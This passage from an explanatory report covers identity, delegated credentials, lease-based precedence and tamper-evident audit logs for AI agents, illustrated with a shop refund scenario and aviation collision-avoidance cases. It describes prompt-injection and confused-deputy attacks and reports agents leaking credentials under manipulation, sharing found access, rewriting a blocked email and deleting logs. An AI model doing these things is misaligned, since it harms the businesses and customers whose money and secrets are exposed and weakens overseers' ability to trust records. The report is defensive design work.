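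Such a test is harder to schedule if the system changes constantly. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that vehicle regulators already require signed software updates for cars that don't learn, but that regulators haven't settled when a system that rewrites itself still counts as the same system.

### An agent that copies itself

If the support agent may refund £500 a day and makes nine copies of itself, the ten instances could pay out £5,000 a day unless they share one limit. The limit should therefore apply to the shop's account. An A-corp would do the same by making every copy draw on the same funds.

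Revoking access requires more detail. Chan and colleagues would give each copy its own ID with a link to the original. If the original read a planted instruction before it was copied, every copy that received its conversation history also has the instruction, and the shop should stop them all. If one copy read the instruction afterwards, stopping that copy may be enough, unless it has passed the instruction on.

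Copies of a model don't necessarily share goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies might cooperate or compete, and their identical weights don't determine which.

### A sub-agent that no longer exists

A sub-agent might wrongly report that it has confirmed the customer's identity and then shut down. By the time the real customer complains, there is no sub-agent left to suspend or penalise. The shop can still compensate the customer, and it can repair the fault if it recorded the sub-agent's version and software. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could remain available after its instance ends, though storage costs may limit how long.

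*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would spread the consequences more widely. The agents that supervised the sub-agent might lose some powers, other agents that should have monitored it might be put on probation, and later agents from the same lineage might get closer scrutiny. These measures could limit further damage even if no agent responds to penalties. Whether they would deter future sub-agents depends on the disputed third premise.

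### Two agents with one memory

The support agent might write "identity confirmed" in notes it shares with the billing agent, which reads them and pays the £4,000. Chan and colleagues leave memory out of their basic definition of an instance, and they treat instances as independent unless those instances interact or affect something they share. The two agents would therefore be separate instances whose histories are relevant to each other. If software combined them into a third agent, that agent would get its own ID, with links to both.

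Arbel and colleagues accept that a shared memory may help make several instances one thick agent. But two agents can read the same notes and still pursue different goals, as human coworkers do.

Suspending the support agent would not remove its false note, so the shop would also have to find and correct what the agent wrote. Sharing notes also weakens joint approval. If the shop requires both agents to approve a refund, and both rely on the same note, one false entry is enough to get approval from both.

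## Credentials and delegated authority

Whichever unit the shop tracks, its agents need a way to show the payment service which of them is calling and for whom, which the shared key doesn't provide. The usual solution is to give each agent its own credential, which expires within minutes and records both the agent and its principal. Much of the technology is older than AI agents because companies already needed to let ordinary programs act for people.

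### Borrowed and long-lived credentials

Many people let an agent log in as them because it is the quickest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from 27 August 2026, describes this as a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, gives examples from members of its AI and identity group in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Some private equity firms have AI assistants that read email and documents with a partner's login, and some insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of those agents wrongly rejects a claim, the rejection is logged under the adjuster's name. The foundation names no firms and gives no counts, so the examples don't show how widespread the practice is.

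Giving the agent its own key helps less if the key lasts for months. Anyone who copies an ordinary API key can use it, and NIST says such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen agents in live systems use tokens valid for four months. Suppose the shop's support agent had a token like that and a limit of £500 a day. If no one noticed, a thief who stole the token on the first day could take about £60,000 (120 × £500) before it expired. With a token that lasted five minutes, the thief could take at most £500. The foundation recommends that tokens for most agent tasks expire within minutes.

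Operators can't always follow this advice. According to the OpenID Foundation, direct access to most language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys in March 2026. An operator can still keep the key from the agent by storing it in a gateway, a separate program that forwards the agent's requests.

### One request, step by step

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes how agents can use short-lived credentials. Its contributors came from companies including Google, Amazon, Meta and PayPal. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the support agent to refund £40 on a customer's order, which is within the agent's £50 limit.

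Before the agent gets a credential, separate software checks that it is running the approved code, a step called attestation. The shop's developers sign a file that lists the program's version and its hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. When the agent starts, the checking software computes the hash of the loaded code and compares it with the one in the signed file. High-risk agents can run in a protected part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The processor creates a pair of keys there, a private one that stays inside and a public one that anyone may see. It then signs a statement that links the public key to the hash of the code loaded there.

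If the check succeeds, the agent receives a short-lived identity document. One way to issue these is SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a name and a certificate to prove it. The program doesn't need a password to get the certificate, so developers have no initial secret to leave in a file. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE among the standards that NIST may use in its project on agents.

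The identity document shows which program is calling, but not for whom. For that the shop can use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The staff member signs in and receives a token from the shop's authorization server, the software that issues tokens. The agent sends the server that token together with its own identity document, and gets back a new token for this one job. This step is called token exchange. The new token might contain the following:

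| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The staff member who asked for the refund |
| Actor | The support agent |
| Scope | Issue refunds |
| Details | Up to £40 on this order, to the original card |
| Audience | The payment service |
| Expiry | Five minutes from now |
| Key | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |

Listing the subject and actor separately matters most for attribution. If the token listed only the staff member, the agent would be impersonating them, and the shop's log would be as misleading as the insurers'.

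The agent then sends the refund request with the token and a signature made with its private key. NIST suggests Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the signature covers the time and the address the agent is calling. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key.

The payment service checks that the authorization server signed the token, that the caller holds the matching key, that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers this refund. A token that passes these checks can still fail the service's own rules. In one of the coalition's sample rules, an invoice agent may make a payment only if all of the following hold:

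- it is acting for an accounts analyst
- the amount is 5,000 or less
- the supplier is on an approved list
- a separate risk score is below 70.

A payment company that accepts only API keys can't run these checks. The shop can run them in a gateway that holds the key, but the payment company will then see only the gateway.

Finally, the shop may need to revoke the token, for example if it discovers that someone has misled the agent. A service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will continue to accept a revoked token until it expires. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends that tokens last only seconds to minutes and that services act on revocation notices as soon as they receive them. With such short lifetimes, an authorization server that breaks down stops every agent within minutes. The coalition accepts this for the most capable agents, as long as the operator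 has planned a fallback such as handing the work to people.

Operators also forget to revoke credentials when they retire an agent. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists these leftover credentials among the main risks of agent identity. An expiry time on each credential limits the damage even if no one remembers the agent.

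### Passing authority from one agent to the next

The £4,000 refund involves more steps. Suppose staff have now confirmed that the customer is genuine, and the refunds manager approves the payment. The manager's authority passes through a delegation chain, and the authorization server issues a new token at each step:

| Holder | What the authority covers | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds manager | Any refund up to £10,000 | The working day |
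| Support agent | Viewing this order and refunding up to £4,000 on it | 15 minutes |
| Billing agent | Refunding up to £4,000 on this order to the original card | 5 minutes |
| Payment tool | One payment of £4,000 to that card | 1 minute |

If Sₖ is the set of actions open to the holder at step k, and Tₖ is the time when that authority ends, the server issues the next token only if

Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ and Tₖ₊₁ ≤ Tₖ

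so no one can pass on more authority than they received, or for longer. If a planted instruction leads the support agent to ask for £9,000, the server refuses, although the manager could have approved that amount. If the billing agent asks to pay a different card, the payment tool never gets a token for it.

This rule compares each token with the one it came from, but not with other tokens from the same source. The support agent could request ten tokens for £4,000 each, all within its authority, that together would allow £40,000 in refunds. The server therefore also has to keep count across tokens, for example by letting the manager's approval cover only one refund. Narrowing the tokens doesn't solve this problem, which also arose with the eighty small refunds.

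The coalition says authority should narrow at each step and must never expand. It also recommends limiting the length of the chain and making revocation cascade, so that if the manager withdraws the approval, the tokens of the support agent, the billing agent and the payment tool should all stop working. This is harder when the chain includes another company's agent, because the shop can't control what that agent does next. The shop can still limit the scope and lifetime of any credentials it hands over.

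Existing token formats are poor at showing the whole chain of agents behind a request. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, a specialist agent, and then an outside service's agent. The final service may receive the identity of only the last agent. The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents, but services are not supposed to base access decisions on those entries. The payment service could therefore record that the support agent was involved, but under the standard it could not refuse the refund for that reason.

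One of the coalition's own patterns would undo much of this work by allowing a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one identity with a group label, although the same paper recommends that organisations start by eliminating shared accounts. If the shop treated its three agents as a crew, the payment service would again be unable to tell them apart.

### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy example described earlier, a stranger used planted text to trick a model into using its own access for the stranger. The same danger arises when one agent delegates work to another.

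Suppose the support agent may refund up to £50 on its own authority and the billing agent up to £5,000. A thief persuades the support agent that a £4,000 refund is urgent, and the support agent passes the request to the billing agent. If the billing agent sends it with its own credential, the payment service receives a genuine credential from an authorised agent for a payment within that agent's limit. The thief has then used the billing agent's authority to exceed the support agent's limit by £3,950.

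The remedy is to make the limit depend on both agents:

refund allowed = min(requester's limit, billing agent's limit) = min(£50, £5,000) = £50

The billing agent would have to use a token derived from the support agent's authority, and the payment service would reject a request for £4,000. But the billing agent also has its own authority, which it needs for regular payments. If its model chooses which credential to use, the thief only has to mislead a second model. Ordinary software should make that choice, so that any task that began with a message from the support agent can use only the support agent's authority.

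According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST considers a combination of four protections necessary to stop a confused deputy: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. In the shop example, without delegation, the payment service can't identify the support agent as the source of the request. Without least privilege, the billing agent's £5,000 is available for every task. If the model can change the policy, a persuasive message can get it to raise the limit. And if a model makes the access decision, a request that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

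None of this helps when the requester has authority for the action. If a planted email misleads an assistant that works for the refunds manager, the lower of the two limits may still allow a refund of thousands of pounds. The assistant needs a token that covers only the manager's current task.

### NIST's ten tenets and the unfinished standards

The four protections come from a list of ten that NIST published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In Biometric Update's summary, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident record that the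 agent can't change should show its actions. Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of what the agent does, where it runs and what data and tools it can use.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Its project is meant to close the gap by building example systems from commercial products and publishing detailed instructions. The February concept paper concentrated on agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The tenets also cover consumer uses, where the problem is harder because a business has little control over the agents its customers choose.

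The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published several of the necessary parts, including standards for exchanging and revoking tokens. Another of its standards, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token specify "up to £40 on this order", where older tokens might specify only "refunds". Other parts are unfinished. In its August post, NIST described WIMSE, which extends the identification of running programs across several systems, as an emerging standard. The post also mentioned work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of the original request along a chain of agents so that authority shrinks as they pass it on. The Model Context Protocol follows a version of OAuth that was still a draft in February.

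Specialists disagree about whether to extend these standards or replace them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said the concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses and that more of the community favours extending what exists, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The case for extension is strong for the shop's own agents, because one organisation controls every step. It is weaker for a chain that crosses several companies, where the OpenID Foundation finds that existing tools only partly work.

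More detailed tokens can also lead to more permission requests for users, since an agent with narrow access has to ask whenever its task changes. NIST warned in its August post that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. It compared this to an attack in which a thief who already has someone's password sends login prompts until the owner approves one to make them stop. The post gives no measurements, but testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, which suggests the concern is justified. NIST points to approved "flight plans", which resemble the bounded plans discussed earlier.

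The same post describes how asking people for information can expose their credentials. The Model Context Protocol has a feature that lets an agent request more information from its user during a task, such as a delivery date, but an agent could also use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to use the feature for sensitive information. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

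### Agents that declare themselves to websites

The shop can issue credentials to its own agents, but not to an assistant that a customer sends to its website. Such an assistant can identify itself by signing each web request with a private key. Its vendor publishes the matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the vendor's private key.

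The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways for a website to decide which signatures to trust. It can use a register of agents vetted in advance, such as the one in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. This gives strong assurance but excludes agents that haven't joined. Or it can accept signed, short-lived statements of who the agent is and what it is trying to do, and decide for itself which signers to believe. This suits the open web better, but a valid signature alone doesn't show that the signer is honest, because a scammer can create a key in a few seconds and sign every request correctly.

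Deciding whom to trust is therefore the harder part. The OpenID Foundation says organisations mostly do this by hand, with lists of approved agents and keys that staff exchange privately. It suggests OpenID Federation, a system in which known authorities sign statements about the organisations they vouch for. A shop that trusted one such authority could check a new assistant automatically. For unknown agents, the coalition recommends cautious defaults such as read-only access, which would let an assistant look at prices but not request a refund.

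Signed requests could help in cases like the Doubao phone, where other companies' systems flagged the phone's agent as a bot. A signature would have let those companies recognise the agent, though they could still have refused it. The coalition describes the relevant standards as emerging and gives no figure for how many agents sign their requests.

Signing is also voluntary. An agent that expects a website to block it has a reason not to sign, and a customer can bypass signing by giving the agent their password. NIST warns that a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

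### What a valid credential leaves unproved

A refund request can reach the payment service with a valid token, the right signature and a recent attestation, but these don't identify the model that chose the refund. Attestation measures the program that loaded on a particular computer. If the shop runs a model on its own machines, the check can include the model's weights, and the coalition would block an agent from high-impact actions if they don't match the signed file. But most of the shop's program is a set of instructions for calling a vendor's model over the internet. The check can confirm that the program requests a particular version, but the shop has to trust the vendor about which version responds.

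A credential also doesn't prove that its rightful holder is using it. Biometric Update cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials during a security test and shared access information with one another. A service that checks only whether a credential works can't tell such an agent from the owner.

Agents can also give their credentials away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by the identity company Okta of agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform. One agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field. Another refused to put a token in a chat but was manipulated into posting a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over a token and then warned that someone should revoke it. Okta sells tools for controlling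 such access, and these are selected cases without failure rates. They still show that a model's caution is poor protection for a secret. Keys that stay inside protected hardware are much harder to leak.

Even so, an attacker may not need the key. If a planted instruction misleads the support agent, the agent will sign the harmful request itself. Attestation succeeds because the agent's code hasn't changed, the key is in the right place, and the token is valid. These checks are all accurate, but the attacker still gets the money if the refund is within the agent's limit.

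The coalition suggests adding the purpose of a request to the token, such as "process an invoice", so that services can compare the purpose with the action. How much the stated purpose proves depends on who or what fills it in. A misled model will state an acceptable purpose, just as it would enter an acceptable reason for a refund. Ordinary software could copy the purpose from the staff member's request, but "sort out this customer's complaint" could cover either an apology or a £4,000 refund. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raises the same concern about agents that have a valid passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) when no one has verified what the user specifically wanted.

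Credentials can also become misleading without any attack. The Kantara Initiative calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change but its authorization stays the same. If the shop approved its support agent when the agent could only look up orders, and later gave it a tool that changes customers' bank details, the old approval is little evidence that the agent is safe to use now. A new attestation would confirm that the shop signed the new code, but not that anyone had reconsidered what the agent should be allowed to do.

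## Deciding which of several systems may act

A valid credential shows that an agent may act, but two agents can each have one and still undo each other's work. For example, the billing agent might have a valid token for the £4,000 refund when the security agent moves to freeze the account because it suspects a takeover. The shop's security rule stops the refund if the freeze comes first, but otherwise the freeze is too late to save the money.

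The security rule can't prevent this on its own. The billing agent's software might check the account at 10:00:00 and find nothing wrong, the security agent might freeze it at 10:00:01, and the payment might leave at 10:00:02. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on timing that no one controls. A race can also happen between two copies of the billing agent. If both pick up the same request, the customer may be paid twice and get £8,000.

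### Ways of choosing

With a fixed rank, one system always overrides another. The shop could rank the security agent above the billing agent for any action on the same account. This is quick and predictable, but the higher system prevails even when it is wrong, so an oversensitive security agent could hold up every refund.

An operator can also divide the work by role, assigning each kind of action to one agent. If only the billing agent may send refunds, the support agent can't refund the same customer again. Roles don't help when two different actions conflict, such as a refund and a freeze.

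Under first-to-claim, the first agent to register a claim may act, and the others wait. This works well between equals, such as two copies of the billing agent working through one queue. It is a poor way to choose between a refund and a freeze, because a thief who moves quickly could get the refund before the freeze is claimed.

Ranking by urgency puts first the action whose delay would do the most harm. An account freeze can't wait an hour, so it goes before a refund, which usually can. The ranking should use measured facts, such as a login from a new country, because an agent that rates its own urgency may give a thief's request a high rating if he says his rent is due tonight.

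Finally, a coordinator, either a person or a program, can receive every request and assign the task to one agent. A coordinator can account for circumstances that a fixed rank does not, but all the agents depend on it, and it needs current information to decide well.

Operators can combine these methods. The shop could divide most work by role and rank security above billing where their work overlaps. It still needs a way to stop an agent that has lost its turn but has not detected this.

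### Leases and fencing tokens

Programmers faced this problem long before language models, in distributed computing, where programs on several machines work on the same data. The simplest solution is a lock. One program claims a record, and the others wait until it releases the claim. The others may wait forever if that program crashes while it holds the lock, so some systems use a lease, which is a lock that expires.

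In the shop, a lease would work like this:

1. The billing agent's software asks a lock service for the right to act on the customer's account.
2. If no other system has that right, the service grants it for 30 seconds and records who holds it.
3. The software checks the account, sends the refund and gives up the lease. If it needs longer, it must renew the lease before the time runs out.
4. If the agent crashes, the lease expires and another system can claim the account.

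A lease alone doesn't prevent an agent that stalls from acting after the lease expires. Agents often pause while they wait for a vendor's model to respond, and a paused program can't check its lease. Checking again just before the payment leaves less time for the lease to expire, but the program could still stall between the check and the payment.

A fencing token closes the gap. It is a number that the lock service attaches to each lease, always higher than the one before. The holder includes its number in every request. The resource, which here is the gateway that keeps the shop's payment key, stores the highest number it has seen for each account. If that number is h and a request arrives with number n, the gateway follows this rule:

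accept the request only if n ≥ h, then set h = n

The table shows what happens when the billing agent stalls.

| Time | Event | Highest number at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The billing agent gets a 30-second lease with number 33 | 32 |
| 10:00:05 | Its software finds no freeze, then stalls | 32 |
| 10:00:30 | The lease expires | 32 |
| 10:00:31 | The security agent gets number 34 and freezes the account through the gateway | 34 |
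| 10:01:05 | The billing agent resumes and sends the refund with number 33 | 34, so the gateway refuses |

The billing agent doesn't have to know that it lost its turn, and the machines don't need matching clocks.

The method can fail between the grant of a new lease and its first use. Suppose the security agent has number 34 but hasn't sent the freeze when the late refund arrives. The highest number the gateway has received is still 32, so it accepts the refund with number 33 and pays it. The shop can prevent this by letting the gateway issue the leases, so that number 33 becomes invalid as soon as the gateway issues number 34.

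Like the other checks, fencing tokens offer no protection if the billing agent can bypass the gateway with its own payment key. They also cannot reverse a payment sent at 10:00:10, before anyone suspected a thief.

The 30-second lease is a compromise. A shorter lease might expire while an honest agent is still working, and a longer one would keep the other agents waiting longer. The security agent shouldn't have to wait at all, since the thief's refund may go out in the meantime. It outranks the billing agent, so the gateway can immediately give it number 34 and stop accepting number 33.

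After the refusal, the billing agent might ask for a new lease and send the refund again with number 35. That number would be valid, because fencing tokens control only the order of requests. The gateway therefore also has to check the refund against the shop's rules again, and the security rule will stop it.

### How two aircraft avoid the same choice

Airliners have used automatic precedence rules for decades. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from Europe's air traffic organisation, describes TCAS II, the most common collision avoidance system. Each aircraft has a unit that tracks nearby traffic by radio. If a collision seems likely, the unit gives its pilots an instruction (a "resolution advisory"), typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. One aircraft may have to climb while the other descends, so the two units must not send both aircraft in the same direction.

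Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier. Under a first-to-claim rule, that unit picks a direction and sends the other aircraft a message ruling out the same one. The other unit then picks the opposite direction.

Occasionally both units detect the danger at the same moment and choose the same direction. They then compare addresses. The country of registration assigns each aircraft a 24-bit address, according to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other reverses. The address is unrelated to which aircraft could turn more easily, but both units can apply the rule at once and get the same answer. EUROCONTROL notes that "coordination" may mislead, because the units only transmit their intended maneuvers and don't negotiate.

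The rule fails if two aircraft have the same address, since neither number is lower. *Mode S Transponder* (2011), a since-withdrawn bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), warned that duplicate addresses could seriously degrade collision avoidance or even disable it. Air traffic controllers' radar system might also discard one of the aircraft as a false echo or swap the two aircraft's labels.

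Monitoring had found a significant number of aircraft in Europe with wrong addresses. EASA said that any wrong address is a potential duplicate, because no one assigned it to that aircraft. The risk of a duplicate is far greater when someone has left the address as all zeros or all ones. EASA didn't consider the problem serious enough for a mandatory order, but recommended testing the equipment at least every two years.

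An arbitrary tie-breaker can also put the wrong aircraft in charge. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) examined a proposed fix for cases where TCAS failed to reverse an instruction that was no longer safe. In one class of cases, the fix could help only half the time, because the aircraft with the lower address controlled the choice.

The current version of TCAS II, 7.1, sets the address rule aside when an aircraft isn't following its advisory. The system then reverses the instruction to the complying aircraft, so that the two no longer move the same way. This can happen only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the original advisory and at least 4 remain before the aircraft are closest to each other. An international standard now requires each unit to check its own aircraft's movement and, if the pilots aren't complying, to base its calculations on that movement.

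### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) had correctly advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller in Zurich gave the Tupolev's crew an instruction that contradicted its advisory. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

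| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew follows |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
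| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the contradiction about three seconds after the first advisory and said that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "descend?", and a few seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend.

The controller had noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft properly apart. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left. Nothing in the reconstruction suggests that he knew of either advisory before the Boeing crew's report, which came 23 seconds after the advisories began. A colleague was resting, which the air navigation company's management had tolerated at night for years.

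The operator's papers listed the pilot in the left seat as the Tupolev's commander, while the aviation ministry's listed the instructor in the right seat, whom the BFU considered to be in command. The copilot who pointed out that the controller and the collision-avoidance system had given conflicting instructions had no official function on the flight.

The investigators counted the controller's late instruction and the descent against the TCAS advisory as immediate causes. They also blamed international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the operators' procedures, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to their analysis, quoted by FlightGlobal, the only response TCAS II allows to an advisory is to follow it. The system therefore depends on clear instructions to crews.

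Current rules are clearer. EUROCONTROL tells pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots report the advisory with a standard phrase, and the controller must then stop trying to change the aircraft's path. When the danger has passed, the pilots report that too, and the controller resumes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take precedence over advisories.

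Despite the written rule, some pilots still follow the controller instead of TCAS, and a controller who hasn't heard about an advisory may issue a conflicting instruction. When one crew disobeys its advisory, the result can be worse than if the aircraft had no TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit has restricted its own advisories to fit a manoeuvre that never happens.

### Whose satellite moves

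Satellite operators have more time to avoid a collision, but face a similar danger if both move. SpaceX's Starlink satellites dodge other objects automatically, and NASA's controllers can move many of their spacecraft. SpaceNews reported that the two organisations had agreed, in a deal NASA announced on 18 March 2021, that Starlink satellites would give way. In their *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, NASA promises to keep its spacecraft on their planned paths unless SpaceX informs it otherwise, so that NASA and Starlink spacecraft don't steer into each other.

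The agreement sets precedence by role, before any emergency arises. Much of it is about keeping both sides' information current. SpaceX supplies its satellites' predicted paths at least three times a day, and NASA supplies warnings of close approaches just as often. If NASA needs to change a spacecraft's course in an emergency, it tries to give at least eight hours' notice.

The agreement also covers satellites that can't follow the rule. If a satellite loses the ability to manoeuvre, SpaceX reports it as soon as practical, and NASA may have to move its own spacecraft instead. Just after launch, when automatic avoidance isn't fully available, the two sides reduce risk by choosing safe launch times. They also work on a backup way to exchange data in case the usual website fails.

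Each side promises only "reasonable efforts", and the agreement creates no new legal claims if either fails. The default also has a gap, because NASA has no reason to doubt that a broken satellite will move until SpaceX discovers and reports the problem.

### What a precedence rule needs

A tie-breaker needs unique identifiers. Duplicates are a mistake in aviation, but software agents can end up with them whenever someone starts another copy. Suppose two copies of the shop's billing agent identify themselves as "billing". If the first copy has the lease and the second asks for one, the lock service may treat the request as a renewal and let both proceed. The lease must therefore identify the specific copy that holds it.

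The systems also need to work from the same information. At Überlingen, the controller and the two crews did not. The shop would have the same problem if the billing agent relied on a ten-minute-old copy of the account record. Both agents should read the current record from the same place, and the billing agent's software should read it only after getting the lease.

Finally, the rule has to cover lost contact, which the examples handle differently. A TCAS unit that has received no message chooses a direction based on the aircraft's positions and movements. NASA holds its course and expects Starlink to move. Under a lease, a holder that stays out of contact eventually loses its right to act.

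If the lock service fails, the shop should stop refunds but let freezes go ahead without a lease, since a mistaken freeze is easier to undo than a mistaken refund.

### How far the examples apply to AI agents

The shop has one advantage over air traffic control, where a pilot can ignore an advisory. An agent that can reach the money only through the gateway can't bypass a refusal. Even if a thief tricks the billing agent into acting as if it has priority, the gateway will still reject number 33.

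Conflicts between AI agents are harder to recognise in advance. TCAS detects one kind of danger, which it can calculate from position and speed. Agents use many different tools, and a lock service can't detect from the names "send refund" and "freeze account" that the two actions conflict. The shop's developers have to make both actions require a lease on the same account. In the travel example from Trofimov and Novikov, the flight and the hotel were separate bookings that drew on the same budget. A lease on each booking would not have prevented the conflict, so the agent would have needed a lease on the budget.

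Timing also differs. TCAS pilots have about five seconds to start responding to a first advisory, while an AI agent may wait an hour for a person's approval. That is longer than any sensible lease, so the billing agent should get its lease after the approval, then check the account again and pay.

A lock service also works only among systems that agree to use it. The shop can require its own agents to use it, but not a customer's assistant or a bank's fraud system. For those, the shop would need an agreement like the one between NASA and SpaceX, with a way for each side to report that it can't do what it agreed to.

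Direct tests of AI agents competing over an action are hard to find in research from 2025 and 2026. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes software that enforces rules on groups of agents. Sub-agents inherit their parents' limits, and an "authority intersection" is meant to stop agents from gaining more authority by working together. This wouldn't settle the shop's conflict, because the billing and security agents are both acting within their authority.

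Besanson tested the approach on a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random starting points. The agents broke no hard limits when the software evaluated the rules without error. When Besanson added errors to the checks, the results suggested that violations rise with the error rate. If the same is true of fencing tokens, they will be only as reliable as the gateway that checks them.

The closest evidence from agent runs is the finding, described earlier, that agents often repeat a call when they can't tell whether it succeeded. A billing agent that resumes after a stall could easily do the same. The shop can test its own system by pausing the billing agent just before it pays, freezing the account, then letting the agent continue. It should repeat the test with two copies of the billing agent, and again with the lock service switched off.

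## Reconstructing who acted from an organisation's own records

Suppose the £4,000 refund goes to a thief. A sub-agent wrongly reported that it had confirmed the customer's identity, so the shop lifted its block on refunds. The refunds manager then approved the payment, and the billing agent sent it. When the real customer complains the next morning, the sub-agent no longer exists and the tokens have expired. The shop has only the records its software made at the time to find out which system was responsible.

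### What to record about each action

SARC, Besanson's proposed system for enforcing rules on groups of agents, attaches six pieces of information to every action:

⟨call chain, planner, executor, tool, authority, constraints evaluated⟩

The call chain starts with the person whose authority the agents are using and lists each agent that passed it on. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that made the tool call. The authority is the set of actions that every member of the chain was allowed to take at that moment. The constraints are the rules the software checked, with the result of each check.

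The table shows this record filled in for the disputed refund. It also shows what the shop would have if its three agents shared a key and it had only the payment service's log, or if its software had kept only the summary "the refund system approved and paid £4,000".

| Field | Full record | Log of the shared key | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call chain | Refunds manager, support agent, billing agent | Missing | Missing |
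| Planner | Support agent | Missing | "The refund system" |
| Executor | Billing agent | Any of the three agents, or someone who stole the key | "The refund system" |
| Tool | Refund function | Refund function | Probably the refund function |
| Authority | One refund of up to £4,000 on this order | Everything the key permits | Missing |
| Constraints evaluated | Manager's approval: given. Suspected takeover: cleared. Original payment: found | Missing | Missing |

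Separate keys would identify the executor in the payment service's log, but not the planner. The summary doesn't show whether a person approved the refund or an agent decided alone, which anyone judging the shop's human oversight would need to know.

The sub-agent that caused the trouble doesn't appear in the call chain because it never passed on any authority to pay. The support agent started it, and it returned an answer. Besanson therefore wants the whole record to be a tree, in which each agent's actions are recorded under the agent that started it. The shop could follow the tree from the payment up to the support agent and then down to the identity check. In a long flat log, an action's connection to the original request can be almost impossible to follow, even if every action has a name beside it.

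Even a tree mainly shows which agent started which. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that logs usually record what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator would still have to work out that the manager's approval was based on the sub-agent's report.

The six fields also need supporting detail. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, an investigator knows that the agent acted but can't reconstruct what it did. For the refund, the shop needs the amount, the destination card, the time, the payment service's reply, the model version and the instance.

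The record should also include refused attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, no one can tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the shop's log had no field for approvals, an auditor would have to mark every refund over £50 "undecidable" instead of "complied" or "violated", and logging ten times as many events wouldn't help.

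### Making records hard to change

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, as in the earlier scenario where an agent deleted firewall logs at an insider's request. The simplest precaution is to have separate software write the log to storage the agent has no permission to change. The enforcement point suits this job because it already records each decision, and it can take the executor's name from the credential without asking the model.

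Someone else may still have access to that storage, such as an administrator or an intruder. A hash chain makes their changes visible. Each record gets a hash, which changes if anyone alters the record, and each hash also covers the one before it:

hₖ = H(recordₖ, hₖ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes the executor in record 40 from "billing" to "support", the hash of record 40 no longer matches the one that the software used for record 41.

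An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from record 40 onwards. Digital signatures prevent this as long as the intruder can't reach the signing key. Deleting the last ten records is harder to detect, because the shortened chain is still valid. The shop can guard against it by regularly sending the latest hash to another organisation or a separate system.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections in four levels: none, append-only storage (where no one can delete or reorder entries), hash chains, and signatures. Only two of the earlier approaches they compared had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

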